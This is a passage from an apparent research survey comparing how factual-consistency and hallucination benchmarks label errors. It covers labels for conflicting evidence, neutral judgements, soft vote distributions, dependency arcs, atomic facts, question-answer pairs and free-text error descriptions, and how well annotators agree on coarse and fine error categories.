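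To detect conflicting evidence, a system must also find both sides of the dispute. Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent model in the study, gave the right verdict for 87% of 63 AVERITEC claims when it received the annotators' evidence, but for only 38% with passages from a simple keyword search. Usmanova and colleagues do not give its scores for separate verdicts, and most of the other models are much older, so it remains unclear whether a current model can recognise conflicting evidence.

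In a sample of errors, the debatable cases were often a choice between "conflicting" and "refuted", where a claim was wrong but the evidence supported part of it. *Peerify* might label such a claim "partially supported", while *FEVEROUS* would label it refuted. A scheme that adds a verdict for conflict still needs a rule for claims with several parts.

If a scheme recorded conflicting evidence and cherry-picking separately, an editor would know whether to report the disagreement or restore the missing context, though not what that context is. AVERITEC combines the two in one label, but partly makes up for this by including a written justification for every verdict.

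### Two kinds of neutral

Sources can also seem to conflict because a sentence has more than one reading. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that "neutral" combines two judgements that have little in common. An item is a "true neutral" if an annotator finds no strong reason to call it entailment or contradiction, and a "conflicting neutral" if the annotator finds strong reasons for both. This division depends on how people reason about a pair of texts, whereas Qiu and colleagues divided neutral examples by the accompanying evidence.

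The correct label for one SNLI item depends on which way two embracing people are facing. In an ordinary embrace they face in opposite directions, but if one is hugging the other from behind, they face the same way. The five annotators were so divided that the dataset gives the item no label, and developers normally leave such items out of training. Nighojkar and colleagues think leaving them out discards useful information.

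They measure agreement on an item as the share of votes for its most common label:

*A* = votes for the most common label / all votes

With five votes, a 3–2 split gives *A* = 0.6. Nighojkar and colleagues classed items with *A* below a threshold as low-agreement, setting the threshold at 0.8 in one run and 1 in another. They built four labelling schemes with four classes each. Three schemes each split one label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. The fourth, which earlier researchers had used, put all low-agreement items into a single "disagreement" class. The team trained five small language models on each scheme, using SNLI and MultiNLI. The scheme with the "disagreement" class had the lowest F1 for every model at both thresholds.

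This is good evidence against using a catch-all class, at least when training a model. It is much weaker evidence for splitting neutral in particular, because splitting entailment or contradiction also beat the catch-all.

The votes are also an imperfect proxy for the two kinds of neutral. An item with three votes for neutral and two for entailment counts as low-agreement, although no annotator chose contradiction. Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' reasons would be a better way to separate the two kinds, but they know of no entailment dataset that asks annotators why they chose "neutral".

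### Averages and distributions

Another approach replaces the three labels with a number. Whether this helps depends on how it handles disagreement between annotators. Suppose 100 people judge two claims about the 12-week blood pressure trial, and each judgement counts as 0 for contradicted, 0.5 for neutral or 1 for supported.

| Claim | Contradicted | Neutral | Supported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
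| High blood pressure runs in families. | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The trial was short. | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, but the claims need different repairs. Everyone agrees that the trial doesn't address heredity, so an editor should find another source or delete the claim. In the other case, the source gives the trial's length and people disagree only about whether 12 weeks is short, so the editor can write "The trial lasted 12 weeks".

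Nighojkar and colleagues describe how the uncertain natural language inference (UNLI) dataset was labeled. Annotators used a slider from "impossible" to "very likely" to rate more than 60,000 pairs from SNLI. Two people rated each pair, and a third joined them if their ratings were at least 20% apart. The published dataset contains only the averages, so a score near 0.5 may mean that the raters all chose the middle or that they chose opposite ends.

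Nighojkar and colleagues also found that pairs labeled "neutral" in SNLI were spread over the whole scale, with a cluster near zero. They suspect that annotators did not know whether an unsupported hypothesis belonged in the middle or at the bottom. Other researchers have reported that training on UNLI can make models worse at related tasks.

Some of the examples that Nighojkar and colleagues present as mismatches make sense if the scores are read as probabilities. One caption describes a singer on stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on *American Idol* scored 0.01. Another describes a boy in a paddling pool, and the hypothesis that he is cooling off in summer scored 0.89. In SNLI, both pairs had four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. Both scores are reasonable, since few singers appear on that programme and people mostly use paddling pools in summer.

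The scale seems to measure how likely a statement is, which the "neutral" label doesn't capture. Using the scale to check generated text is therefore risky, because a likely statement may still have no source. Likelihood also doesn't explain every score. "A man sits on a ledge" scored 0.88 against a caption about a woman on a ledge, and nobody can find out why without the separate ratings.

Keeping every vote avoids the problem with averages. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, in *AMBIFC*, do this for about 10,000 claims based on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators compared each claim with passages from Wikipedia. At least five people judged every passage that the researchers used to test predicted verdicts, and the dataset represents the result as a "soft label", the share of votes for each verdict. Three votes for "refuted" and two for "neutral"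 become:

(supported, neutral, refuted) = (0, 0.4, 0.6)

Annotators disagreed about the claim that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. The evidence indicates that recording is illegal if done secretly. Some annotators marked the claim as refuted because open recording is legal. Others chose neutral because the claim does not specify whether the recording is secret. Glockner and colleagues regard both answers as valid, and the best system in their tests learned to predict the distribution of votes.

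The disagreement in AMBIFC doesn't seem to come from carelessness. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the annotations, only 3.2% departed from the guidelines. Annotators could also flag a passage if they were unsure, and agreement was lower on flagged passages. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.21 for passages that someone had flagged and 0.55 for the rest.

Annotators who reached different verdicts had often relied on different sentences. In passages where at least two annotators shared a verdict, agreement on the choice of evidence sentences (alpha) was 0.26 among all annotators but 0.57 among those with the same verdict. A tool that showed which sentences each group relied on would help an editor more than the vote shares alone.

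Five votes give only a rough distribution. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose "refuted", the share choosing it in a random group of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 points in a group of 100. ChaosNLI, which both Glockner et al. and Nighojkar et al. discuss, has 100 annotations per item, mostly for items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Few teams could afford 100 annotations for every claim a model writes, so in practice a system would have to predict the votes.

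Even a perfect prediction would not identify the error. An editor could tell from the label (0, 0.4, 0.6) that readers will disagree about the Illinois claim, but not that the missing word is "secretly". A vague term, an unclear pronoun or a difficult passage could produce the same split.

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) make a related objection in *DIS2DIS*, although both had worked on AMBIFC. They argue that soft labels are hard to interpret, and that cherry-picking, which AVERITEC's fourth verdict names, is only one kind of ambiguity and implies intent. They prefer to explain an ambiguity by rewriting the claim so that the evidence clearly supports it. For example, one claim is that the king of Cambodia has power, but according to the source, the king has no political power, though Norodom Sihanouk's word often carried influence. The rewritten claim is that the king "has no political power,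 but has had influence", which shows the reader that the word "power" was ambiguous.

Writing such a revision requires careful reading. In a screening question, annotators had to correct the claim that gold is the highest award for an album, using a text that goes on to describe platinum, multi-platinum and diamond awards. About 15% changed "gold" to "platinum", apparently because they stopped reading once they found the error. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos therefore passed each revised claim to another annotator until someone judged it supported, up to a limit of three revisions. About half the claims needed only one edit. Human evaluators judged that a model trained on the 1,501 resulting examples removed the ambiguity 72% of the time.

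## Smaller units and written descriptions of errors

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos rewrite a claim to show readers what was wrong with it, so they need no list of error types. Other researchers also work without such a list. Some keep a simple verdict but apply it to smaller pieces of text, so a failed piece shows where the error is. Others replace the label with a one-sentence description of the error, written by a person or a model.

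A news summary can show how the smaller units differ. Its source article reports that a man died during a measles epidemic in Swansea. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem examination could not establish whether the disease killed him, and an inquest had not yet opened. The summary, slightly reworded, reads: "An inquest has been opened into the death of a man who died of measles, after a post-mortem examination failed to establish how he caught the illness." It makes three mistakes. It gives measles as the cause of death, says the inquest has already opened, and misstates what the examination failed to establish.

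### Grammatical links

The smallest units are single links between words. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) takes these links from a dependency parse, which connects each word of a sentence to the word it depends on and names the grammatical relation, such as subject or object. Each connection is called an arc. In the summary, one arc joins "died" to "man" and another joins "died" to "measles". A source entails an arc if it entails the relationship between the two words. The article establishes that a man died but not what he died of, so the arc to "measles" is the only one it does not entail.

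The method has three steps:

1. A parser extracts the arcs of the generated sentence and skips those that carry little meaning, such as arcs for punctuation, articles and auxiliary verbs.
2. A trained model reads the source and the sentence, and estimates the probability that the source entails each remaining arc. It has only two labels, so "non-entailed" covers both neutral and contradicted arcs.
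3. The average of these probabilities becomes the score of the whole sentence.

Strictly speaking, one failed arc makes a sentence wrong, but the lowest arc probability proved too unstable to use as a score. The sentence score is therefore the average. If nine arcs get 0.95 and the tenth gets 0.05, the sentence still scores 0.86, so anyone looking for the error has to read the separate probabilities.

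Goyal and Durrett labeled their training data automatically, because human annotators would have had to know the grammatical relations and isolate the meaning of each arc. They had a model write ten paraphrases of each sentence and assumed that the lowest-ranked ones contained errors. New arcs in those paraphrases generally counted as non-entailed, while arcs that also appeared in the original or in a trusted paraphrase counted as entailed. On 100 sentence pairs, the automatic labels matched manual ones 82% of the time.

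In a test with 373 pairs of summaries, each containing one correct and one faulty summary, the arc model preferred the correct one 83.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best model that judged whole sentences and 83.9% for people. With equal amounts of training data from MultiNLI, the arc model led 78.5% to 68.8%. On paraphrases, the two approaches tied at 79%. So judging smaller pieces didn't make the overall verdict worse, and it showed where the error was.

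### Atomic facts

Few readers would want to check a text arc by arc, so a more readable unit is useful. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Such a sentence would be rejected under a strict verdict, and they avoid a "partial support" label because its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, gives the same reason. Annotators in *Peerify* had trouble with "partially supported", which suggests that the concern is justified.

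The score relies on three assumptions: the source settles each fact beyond debate, every fact is equally important, and the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions roughly hold there. They seem less safe elsewhere, since Niwa and colleagues use importance labels and AVERITEC includes a verdict for conflicting evidence.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, first split each biography into facts, and human annotators then revised the result. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so how much counts as "one piece of information" is a matter of judgement. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system had written the text.

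About 70% of their disagreements came from real doubt about whether Wikipedia supported the fact. This happened even with the five-word claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of Fischer's Wikipedia article identifies him as one, but the article also says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector some fifty years before Fischer patented one.

Splitting a sentence into facts also creates facts that depend on one another. One sentence said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, but Wikipedia supported only one appearance. For each of the other two, annotators marked the fact that it is a television show as irrelevant, because that fact belongs in the biography only if Garcia appeared in the show.

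### Questions and answers

An atomic fact can still combine several relationships. "The man died of measles" asserts both that he died and that measles killed him, and if the fact is marked as wrong, the label doesn't show which part is at fault. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) therefore propose QASemConsistency, which divides a text into short question-and-answer pairs.

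The idea comes from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a logical notation that treats an event as a thing and states each participant's role separately. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes four statements: there was a buying, Mary did it, a book was what she bought, and it happened yesterday. QASemConsistency turns each role into a question about the predicate, paired with its answer: "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". Annotators can judge these pairs without training in linguistics.

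This table shows how the three methods treat the measles summary. The atomic facts and most of the pairs come from Cattan and colleagues, and the arcs follow Goyal and Durrett's definition. "Yes" means the article supports the unit.

| Mistake | Arcs | Atomic fact | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of death | died–man: yes; died–measles: no | The man died of measles: no | Who died? A man: yes. How did someone die? From measles: no |
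| Timing of the inquest | opened–inquest: probably yes | An inquest into the death of a man has been opened: no | What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man: no |
| Purpose of the examination | establish–examination: yes; establish–caught: no | The examination failed to establish how he got measles: no | What didn't establish something? The examination: yes. What didn't something establish? How he got the illness: no |

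The arcs may miss the second mistake because the article also connects "inquest" with "opened", and the method skips the auxiliary verbs that distinguish "has been" from "will be". The model could still detect the tense from the rest of the sentence, but no arc represents it.

In the full comparison, the article supports one of five atomic facts and seven of twelve pairs. Much of the difference comes from pairs that nobody would dispute, such as "Who died? A man". The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the summary is better, and scores based on different units aren't comparable.

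The pairs also aren't always minimal. One of the twelve pairs is "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", which Cattan and colleagues mark as supported even though the answer repeats the unsupported cause of death. The annotator has to know which part of the answer to check for that question.

### Annotating and detecting faulty pairs

Cattan and colleagues collected judgements on 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and the answers of AI search engines. A parser wrote the pairs, and an annotator removed nonsensical ones, such as "Where did someone militantise?" Crowd workers then judged the rest in two steps:

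1. They marked whether the source mentions or implies each answer. If a summary said that a woman had died and the article mentioned no woman, every pair with the answer "a woman" failed automatically.
2. They judged each remaining pair against the source, with all the pairs for one predicate shown together.

Three workers judged each text, after training and with continuing feedback. They earned $1.50 for two summaries, $3.00 for two biographies or $2.50 for one search answer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for summaries, 0.78 for biographies and 0.67 for search answers, compared with 0.58 in FRANK for whether a sentence contains an error. Cattan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the small units. That is plausible, but the texts and the training also differed. The 3,098 pairs are also not all separate judgements, because one decision about an answer can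 settle several pairs.

For 27% of predicates, the source supported some pairs and not others, so a single verdict on the whole predicate would have hidden the difference. The small units also exposed errors that earlier annotators had missed. Of 74 summaries, 10 had at least one pair that failed even though they had passed an earlier check in which annotators marked faulty words. On review, seven of these contained an error, two were debatable and one was sound. One of the seven said that the United States had suspended talks meant to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, when the talks were meant to sustain one.

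Models did worse at the task than people did. GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy, at 75.7% for summaries, 82.4% for biographies and 79.2% for search answers. MiniCheck, with only 770 million parameters, came within three to six points of it. The question format seems to help. When Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by three to six points, although a small model did the rewriting and may have introduced mistakes. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

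### What the location of an error reveals

A failed question-answer pair often shows which element is wrong. If "When did someone buy something? Yesterday" fails, the time is wrong, so the question word partly serves as an error category. The first annotation step also separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, as Maynez and colleagues defined them.

A failed question-answer pair does not show whether the source gives a different answer or none. "How did someone die? From measles" would fail both if the article gave the cause as a heart attack and if the cause were unknown. Min and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to know why Perplexity AI still produced so many unsupported facts even though it could search the web. The labels did not show the reason, so they sorted 30 of the facts by hand.

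| Reason | Facts |
|---|---|
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word, such as a date or name | 10 |
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts the fact in a less direct way | 3 |
| The page lacks something it would mention if it were true | 7 |
| The statement is subjective | 5 |
| The fact is irrelevant to the person | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |

Three of the thirty facts needed no repair, and the seven in the third row would probably have to be deleted or checked elsewhere. Min and colleagues had to invent a set of categories to learn this.

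Smaller units are also poorly suited to detecting omissions. Goyal and Durrett note that their method judges only the arcs in the generated text, so it cannot detect missing ones. If the source says that the drug lowered blood pressure in combination with a low-salt diet, the claim "The drug lowered blood pressure" has no arc or question-answer pair about the diet. A strict annotator may still reject "What lowered something? The drug", but a lenient one could approve every unit even though the claim is misleading.

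Splitting text into smaller units can also lose the relationships between them. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent, although cause and effect are reversed. Their method also keeps adjectives attached to nouns. If the source mentions John's red car and the text says that his blue car was damaged, the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" fails as a whole, which doesn't show whether the colour or the damage is wrong. Splitting does not always improve the verdict either. It did not help entrants to SciHal, a contest in detecting hallucinations in scientific text.

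### Descriptions in place of labels

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* that every fixed format limits which errors it can express. In the source text of their example, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the authorities investigate. After a month, the police conclude that Philips may continue without restrictions. The summary says that Amazon had record sales, was investigated for a month and was ordered by the police to stop operating. It is wrong about the record sales, the company and the outcome.

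| Format | What a checker can mark | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | "Amazon" | "Record" is not an entity, so the checker cannot mark it. |
| Spans | "Record number of sales" | "Record" alone would do as well. Marking the phrase about the police order could suggest that somebody else gave it. |
| Atomic facts | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" | The company, the authority or the order itself could be wrong. |
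| Question-answer pairs | "When was someone investigated? Following Amazon's record number of sales" | The answer combines the company, the timing and the record. |

They propose writing one description for each error. The description of the company error would be that the summary names Amazon but the police investigated Philips, so an editor would know what is wrong and what to write instead. The description of the "record" error would be that the source text gives a sales figure but does not call it a record, so the editor would know to delete the word.

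Annotation rules could settle how much of a phrase to mark, and labeling each span with an error category would remove some of the remaining doubt. The objection to atomic facts is harder to answer, because under any annotation rule, a single verdict on a fact with three elements can't show which of them is wrong.

### From DeFacto to FINAL

To test models on this task, Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL from an earlier dataset, DeFacto. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) created DeFacto to study how written feedback helps correct news summaries, and described it in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. Their crowd workers decided whether a summary had errors, classified any errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, explained their decision, chose a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for correcting the summary,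 and corrected it. Workers earned $1.20 to $2.00 per summary, which at the stated rate of $12 an hour allows six to ten minutes.

Agreement between workers was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for whether a summary had any error and only 0.19 for whether it had an intrinsic one. Different workers' explanations of the same summary had an average word overlap of 30.5 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for their corrected summaries. Much of this gap arises because the corrected summaries all started from the same text, but the low overlap between explanations shows why they can't be compared by matching words.

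The explanations did help with repairs. T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, edited faulty summaries with and without them. The average score under Goyal and Durrett's arc method rose from 0.835 without an explanation to 0.899 with one, close to the 0.905 for human corrections. However, people had already found these errors, and when the model had to write its own explanation before editing, the score was 0.867.

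An explanation that is good enough for editing may still be too imprecise for a benchmark. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent in DeFacto and 500 labelled consistent, and converted the explanations into separate error descriptions themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. They estimate from a sample that 25% of the explanations were usable as written, 48% only needed dividing into separate errors, and 27% required expert work. One explanation cited information "not found in the source, e.g. BDO title, etc.", but did not mention that the article never gives a darts player's nationality. Another listed "the past decade" as an error, although the article supported it.

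Many errors had not been recorded. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could and then rejected its false alarms, which raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. Missing labels are therefore a serious problem in their own right, and a more detailed format cannot fix it.

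Some cases remained undecidable, such as a summary which said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the space station, when the article said only that the time had come for his departure. The researchers dropped 181 such summaries, which makes the benchmark less ambiguous than real text. Of the 1,405 that remained, about 45% had more than one error. Two annotators who reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 summaries agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. This measures whether people can recognise a suggested error, which is easier than finding it or describing it in the same way.

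### Scores and typical mistakes

Four models had to list every error in each summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Splitting the summary into atomic facts first, as in FActScore, lowered the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.55. These 2024 models are far behind current ones, so the scores are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what models can do now.

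The models also identified faulty summaries better when they had to describe the errors than when they only had to say whether there were any. With the yes-or-no question, they raised fewer false alarms but missed many more faulty summaries. A developer who needs only two labels may therefore still benefit from asking for descriptions and discarding them.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues highlight two mistakes. One was that the models often overlooked details that were true but absent from the source. For example, if an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid was Ryugu, the article still doesn't support the name. To test whether the models' own knowledge caused this mistake, annotators took true details that GPT-4o had missed and replaced them with false ones. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details, so it had apparently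 accepted the true ones based on its own knowledge.

The models also flagged harmless omissions, although the prompt told them to examine only what was in the summary. For example, they flagged one summary for not mentioning that the mission was a major achievement. The instruction is reasonable, but a model that learns to ignore all omissions could also miss a dropped condition, such as the low-salt diet.

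### Matching and counting descriptions

Two people can describe the same error in different words, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues use GPT-4o to match a model's descriptions with those in the reference list. One summary says police clashed with squatters at a gold mine in northern Peru.

| Reference errors | Model's descriptions | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The article does not mention Peru. | – | Missed |
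| The article does not say that it is a gold mine. | The article never specifies the mineral. | Yes |
| The article does not place the mine in the north. | The article gives no location. | Yes |
| – | The summary leaves out the dead and injured officers. | False alarm |

Two of the model's three descriptions are right, and they cover two of the three reference errors, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Describing the same error twice lowers a model's precision. Compared with human matching on 140 summaries, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, which is accurate enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart.

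However, the matching rule treats two descriptions as a match if they concern the same information in the summary, "regardless of wording or reasoning". If a model's description stated that the article places the mine in the south, the model would get credit for the third error, even though the article doesn't state this and an editor who trusted the description would insert a new mistake. FINAL's scores therefore measure whether a model can locate errors, but they don't test whether its explanations are correct, which is what would make the descriptions useful.

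Descriptions are also hard to count by type. A developer can see that a model made 300 errors last month and 250 this month, but not whether it now gets fewer dates wrong, because one description may say "the wrong year" and another "1969 should be 1996". Someone has to read the descriptions and group them first. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did this to explain the models' mistakes, sorting 150 missed errors and 100 false alarms per model into nine named categories. Anyone who groups descriptions has to define the categories and the boundaries between them, as FRANK and RAGTruth did before annotation started.

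## How consistently people apply finer labels, and at what cost

Error categories can guide a repair only if different people put the same error in the same category, whether during annotation or when grouping descriptions afterwards. The most direct evidence comes from SciHal, a 2025 contest in detecting hallucinations in scientific answers, because each of its claims has both a coarse and a fine label. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* describes how Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) built the dataset at the publisher Elsevier.

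### Eight labels for scientific claims

Elsevier runs a research assistant, Scopus AI, that answers questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Li and colleagues selected 488 of its users' questions in five fields, including medicine and engineering, and extracted 4,592 claims from its answers. They had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims so that every type of error would be represented. (Two teams that entered the contest put the figure at 75%.) Specialists in each field then labelled the claims using a decision tree:

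1. Can the abstracts settle the claim? If not, it is unverifiable, and the annotator records whether the abstracts are at least related to it.
2. If they can, does a passage directly entail the claim without another passage contradicting it? If so, the label is "entailment".
3. If not, does a passage directly contradict the claim? If so, the annotator chooses between a wrong entity, a wrong number and an opposite meaning.
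4. If no passage does, the claim counts as an indirect contradiction, and the annotator chooses between missing information and misinterpretation.

| Verdict | Label | Example | Share of claims | F1 between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entailment | The source says it is rainy and windy, and the claim says it is rainy. | 38.7% | 0.62 |
| Unverifiable | Related | The claim adds that the rain is causing floods. | 20.3% | 0.31 |
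| Unverifiable | Unrelated | The claim gives a man's country of birth. | 4.1% | 0.14 |
| Contradicted | Opposite meaning | The source says it is windy, and the claim says it is not. | 15.4% | 0.40 |
| Contradicted | Misinterpretation | Exercise cuts a risk by 30%, and the claim says it eliminates the risk. | 10.8% | 0.27 |
| Contradicted | Entity error | The claim credits the BBC's forecast to The Weather Channel. | 5.6% | 0.26 |
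| Contradicted | Numeric error | A concentration of 80% becomes 90%. | 2.9% | 0.50 |
| Contradicted | Missing information | Exercise helps when combined with a good diet, and the claim omits the diet. | 2.1% | 0.04 |

The tree classifies a dropped condition as a contradiction because step 4 allows no other verdict. Anuyah and colleagues label the same fault "not enough evidence". The contest's task is described as multi-label, but each claim gets only one label.

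One specialist labelled each claim and justified the choice in one to three sentences. If an in-house model gave the same label, that label was final. The model gave a different label for about half the claims, and a second specialist labelled those independently. A third specialist, who could read both labels and justifications, settled any disagreement between the first two.

### What the experts disagreed about

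Two experts labelled 2,466 claims. Their agreement was poor with three labels and somewhat worse with eight. They agreed on 55% of the claims with three labels (Cohen's kappa 0.297) and 44% with eight (kappa 0.23).

The two experts' agreement varied widely by category. Li and colleagues measured it with F1, scoring one expert's labels against the other's. For each label, F1 is twice the number of claims that both experts gave that label, divided by the total number of times they used it. One expert used "numeric error" 27 times and the other 45 times, and they agreed on 18 claims, so its F1 is 36/72, or 0.50. They used "missing information" 105 and 79 times but agreed on only 4 claims, so its F1 is 8/184, or 0.04. Two numbers are easy to compare, but to identify a dropped condition, an annotator must notice that something is absent and decide that it matters.

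Li and colleagues also published tables showing how often each pair of labels occurred. The figures below are new calculations from those tables and do not appear in the paper.

| What the two experts disagreed about | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the source supports the claim | 861 | 62% |
| Whether the claim is contradicted or unverifiable | 247 | 18% |
| Which subtype applies | 277 | 20% |
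| All disagreements with eight labels | 1,385 | 100% |

This weakens the objection that fine labels are too unreliable to use. Three labels would still leave 1,108 of these disagreements, and two would leave 861. Merging the labels into "supported" and "not supported" raises agreement to 65%, but the experts would then agree on 50% of the claims by chance:

kappa = (0.651 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.30

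That is no better than the kappa for three labels. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the source supports the claim, which annotators must do under every scheme.

The same tables show that the fine labels are too inconsistent to guide repairs on these claims. Both experts rejected 901 claims but gave the same detailed label to only 377 of them (42%). Even among the 654 claims to which they gave the same failing verdict, they chose the same subtype only 58% of the time. Kappa for the subtype was about 0.37 when both said "contradicted" but 0.05 when both said "unverifiable", so their agreement on whether the abstracts were related to the claim was barely better than chance. At least one expert chose "missing information" for 180 claims, and for 82 of these the other expert called the claim supported, so an editor relying on the second expert would have left the claim unchanged.

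These are the hard cases, since an expert and a model had already disagreed about each one. If a second expert had agreed with the first on all the remaining claims, overall agreement would be about 76% with three labels and 70% with eight. These are upper limits, because nobody measured agreement on the remaining claims. The experts seem to have chosen only among the eight labels, since the three-label counts exactly match the merged eight-label counts. Agreement might have been higher or lower if experts had been asked to choose among only the three labels.

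Inserting errors of known types did not make those types easy to identify afterwards. Li and colleagues instructed the language model to balance the types, so each should make up about 9% of the claims. But in the final labels, "missing information" makes up 2% and "related but unverifiable" 20%. The model may have failed to make the intended omissions, or the experts may have missed them.

### Entrants' scores and complaints

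Eleven teams entered the three-label task, where the best test score was 0.62, and seven entered the eight-label task, where it was 0.47. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, weighted by how common each label is. The organisers took the test claims from the same disputed half of the data. By the same measure, the first expert's labels would score about 0.54 against the second's with three labels and 0.43 with eight (again a new calculation). The comparison is loose because the teams were scored against adjudicated labels, which should be more reliable. Still, the low scores may reflect inconsistent labels as much as weak models.

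Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), who won the three-label task, suspected that annotators had applied the labels inconsistently. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, they found very similar claims with different labels. When a claim contained information missing from its abstracts, annotators sometimes marked it as contradicted and sometimes as unverifiable, even with nearly identical justifications. Some annotators accepted a claim only if the abstracts stated it explicitly, while others also accepted reasonable inferences.

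These inconsistencies affected which systems did well. A combination of three small models trained on SciHal's labels scored 0.60 on the half of the test data used during the contest, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which both worked from written definitions, scored 0.49 and 0.43. Schopf and colleagues think training helped the small models learn the annotators' habits, while the prompted models followed the definitions and lost points where the annotators hadn't followed them. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split claims into parts lowered its score to 0.44, because it rejected a whole claim over one unsupported detail that annotators had let pass.

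*From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) includes an example of a real error with a debatable label. The claim is that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics at harmful levels. According to the annotator, the abstracts report contamination only in engineered water systems. All three of the paper's systems labelled the claim "supported", which is clearly wrong. The official label is "contradicted", but "unverifiable" is at least as reasonable, because a finding about engineered systems doesn't rule out contamination elsewhere.

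### Other comparisons of coarse and fine labels

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in agreement between coarse and fine labels. Professional annotators read sentences from model-written answers in five languages. They judged whether the supplied passages supported each sentence and chose one of ten more specific reasons. In an extended set, five people judged every sentence. The table gives their agreement by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but is less affected than kappa when one label is very common.

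| Language | Sentences | Supported or not | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 276 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 370 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 208 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The gap overstates how much disagreement matters for repairing errors. Three of the ten reasons apply only to supported sentences, such as those that paraphrase a passage or follow logically from it. Two annotators who disagree about which of these three applies still agree that nothing needs fixing, and at least about two-thirds of the sentences in the main dataset are supported. The published figures don't separate this harmless disagreement from disagreement about errors.

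When annotators agree poorly on error types, counts of each type can be misleading. In the main dataset, annotators labelled 10% of the English sentences as wrong reasoning, compared with under 2% in every other language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute such differences to the questions and the models' accuracy. But different people annotated each language, so the English annotators may have used the label more freely. If so, a developer relying on these counts could spend time on a reasoning problem that mostly reflects how the annotators used the label.

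Other studies report high agreement on fine labels. In *HIVE* (2026), two annotators of 120 answers had a kappa of 0.883 for whether an answer was correct and 0.799 for the type of hallucination. *How Are Citations Wrong* (2026) uses categories very similar to SciHal's and reports kappas of 0.763 and 0.634, but from only 15 and 49 citations. The kappa of 0.80 for the narrow types in *HalluTruthQA-4K* came from reviewers checking an expert's work. Annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reached an average of 0.83, but they saw the original text beside a version with an inserted error, which makes the error much easier to find than when repairing a generated answer with no correct version to compare it with.

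Agreement also depends on the type of error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a model judge with human annotators on records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. Kappa was at least 0.595 for errors that a reader can identify from one place in the record, such as a wrong fact. It was at most 0.211 for logical errors and wrong references, which require comparing several steps.

Some categories are so hard to apply that annotators label the same item differently the second time. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026) had annotators label 90 descriptions of video clips twice, using 24 error categories. For Italian, agreement between the two rounds (kappa) was 0.63 for an action attributed to the wrong character, but 0.26 for a wrong action and 0.19 for a missing name. The lowest figure was for an omission, as in SciHal. These figures come from few examples, but differences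 of opinion between annotators cannot explain them.

### Locating an error and naming it

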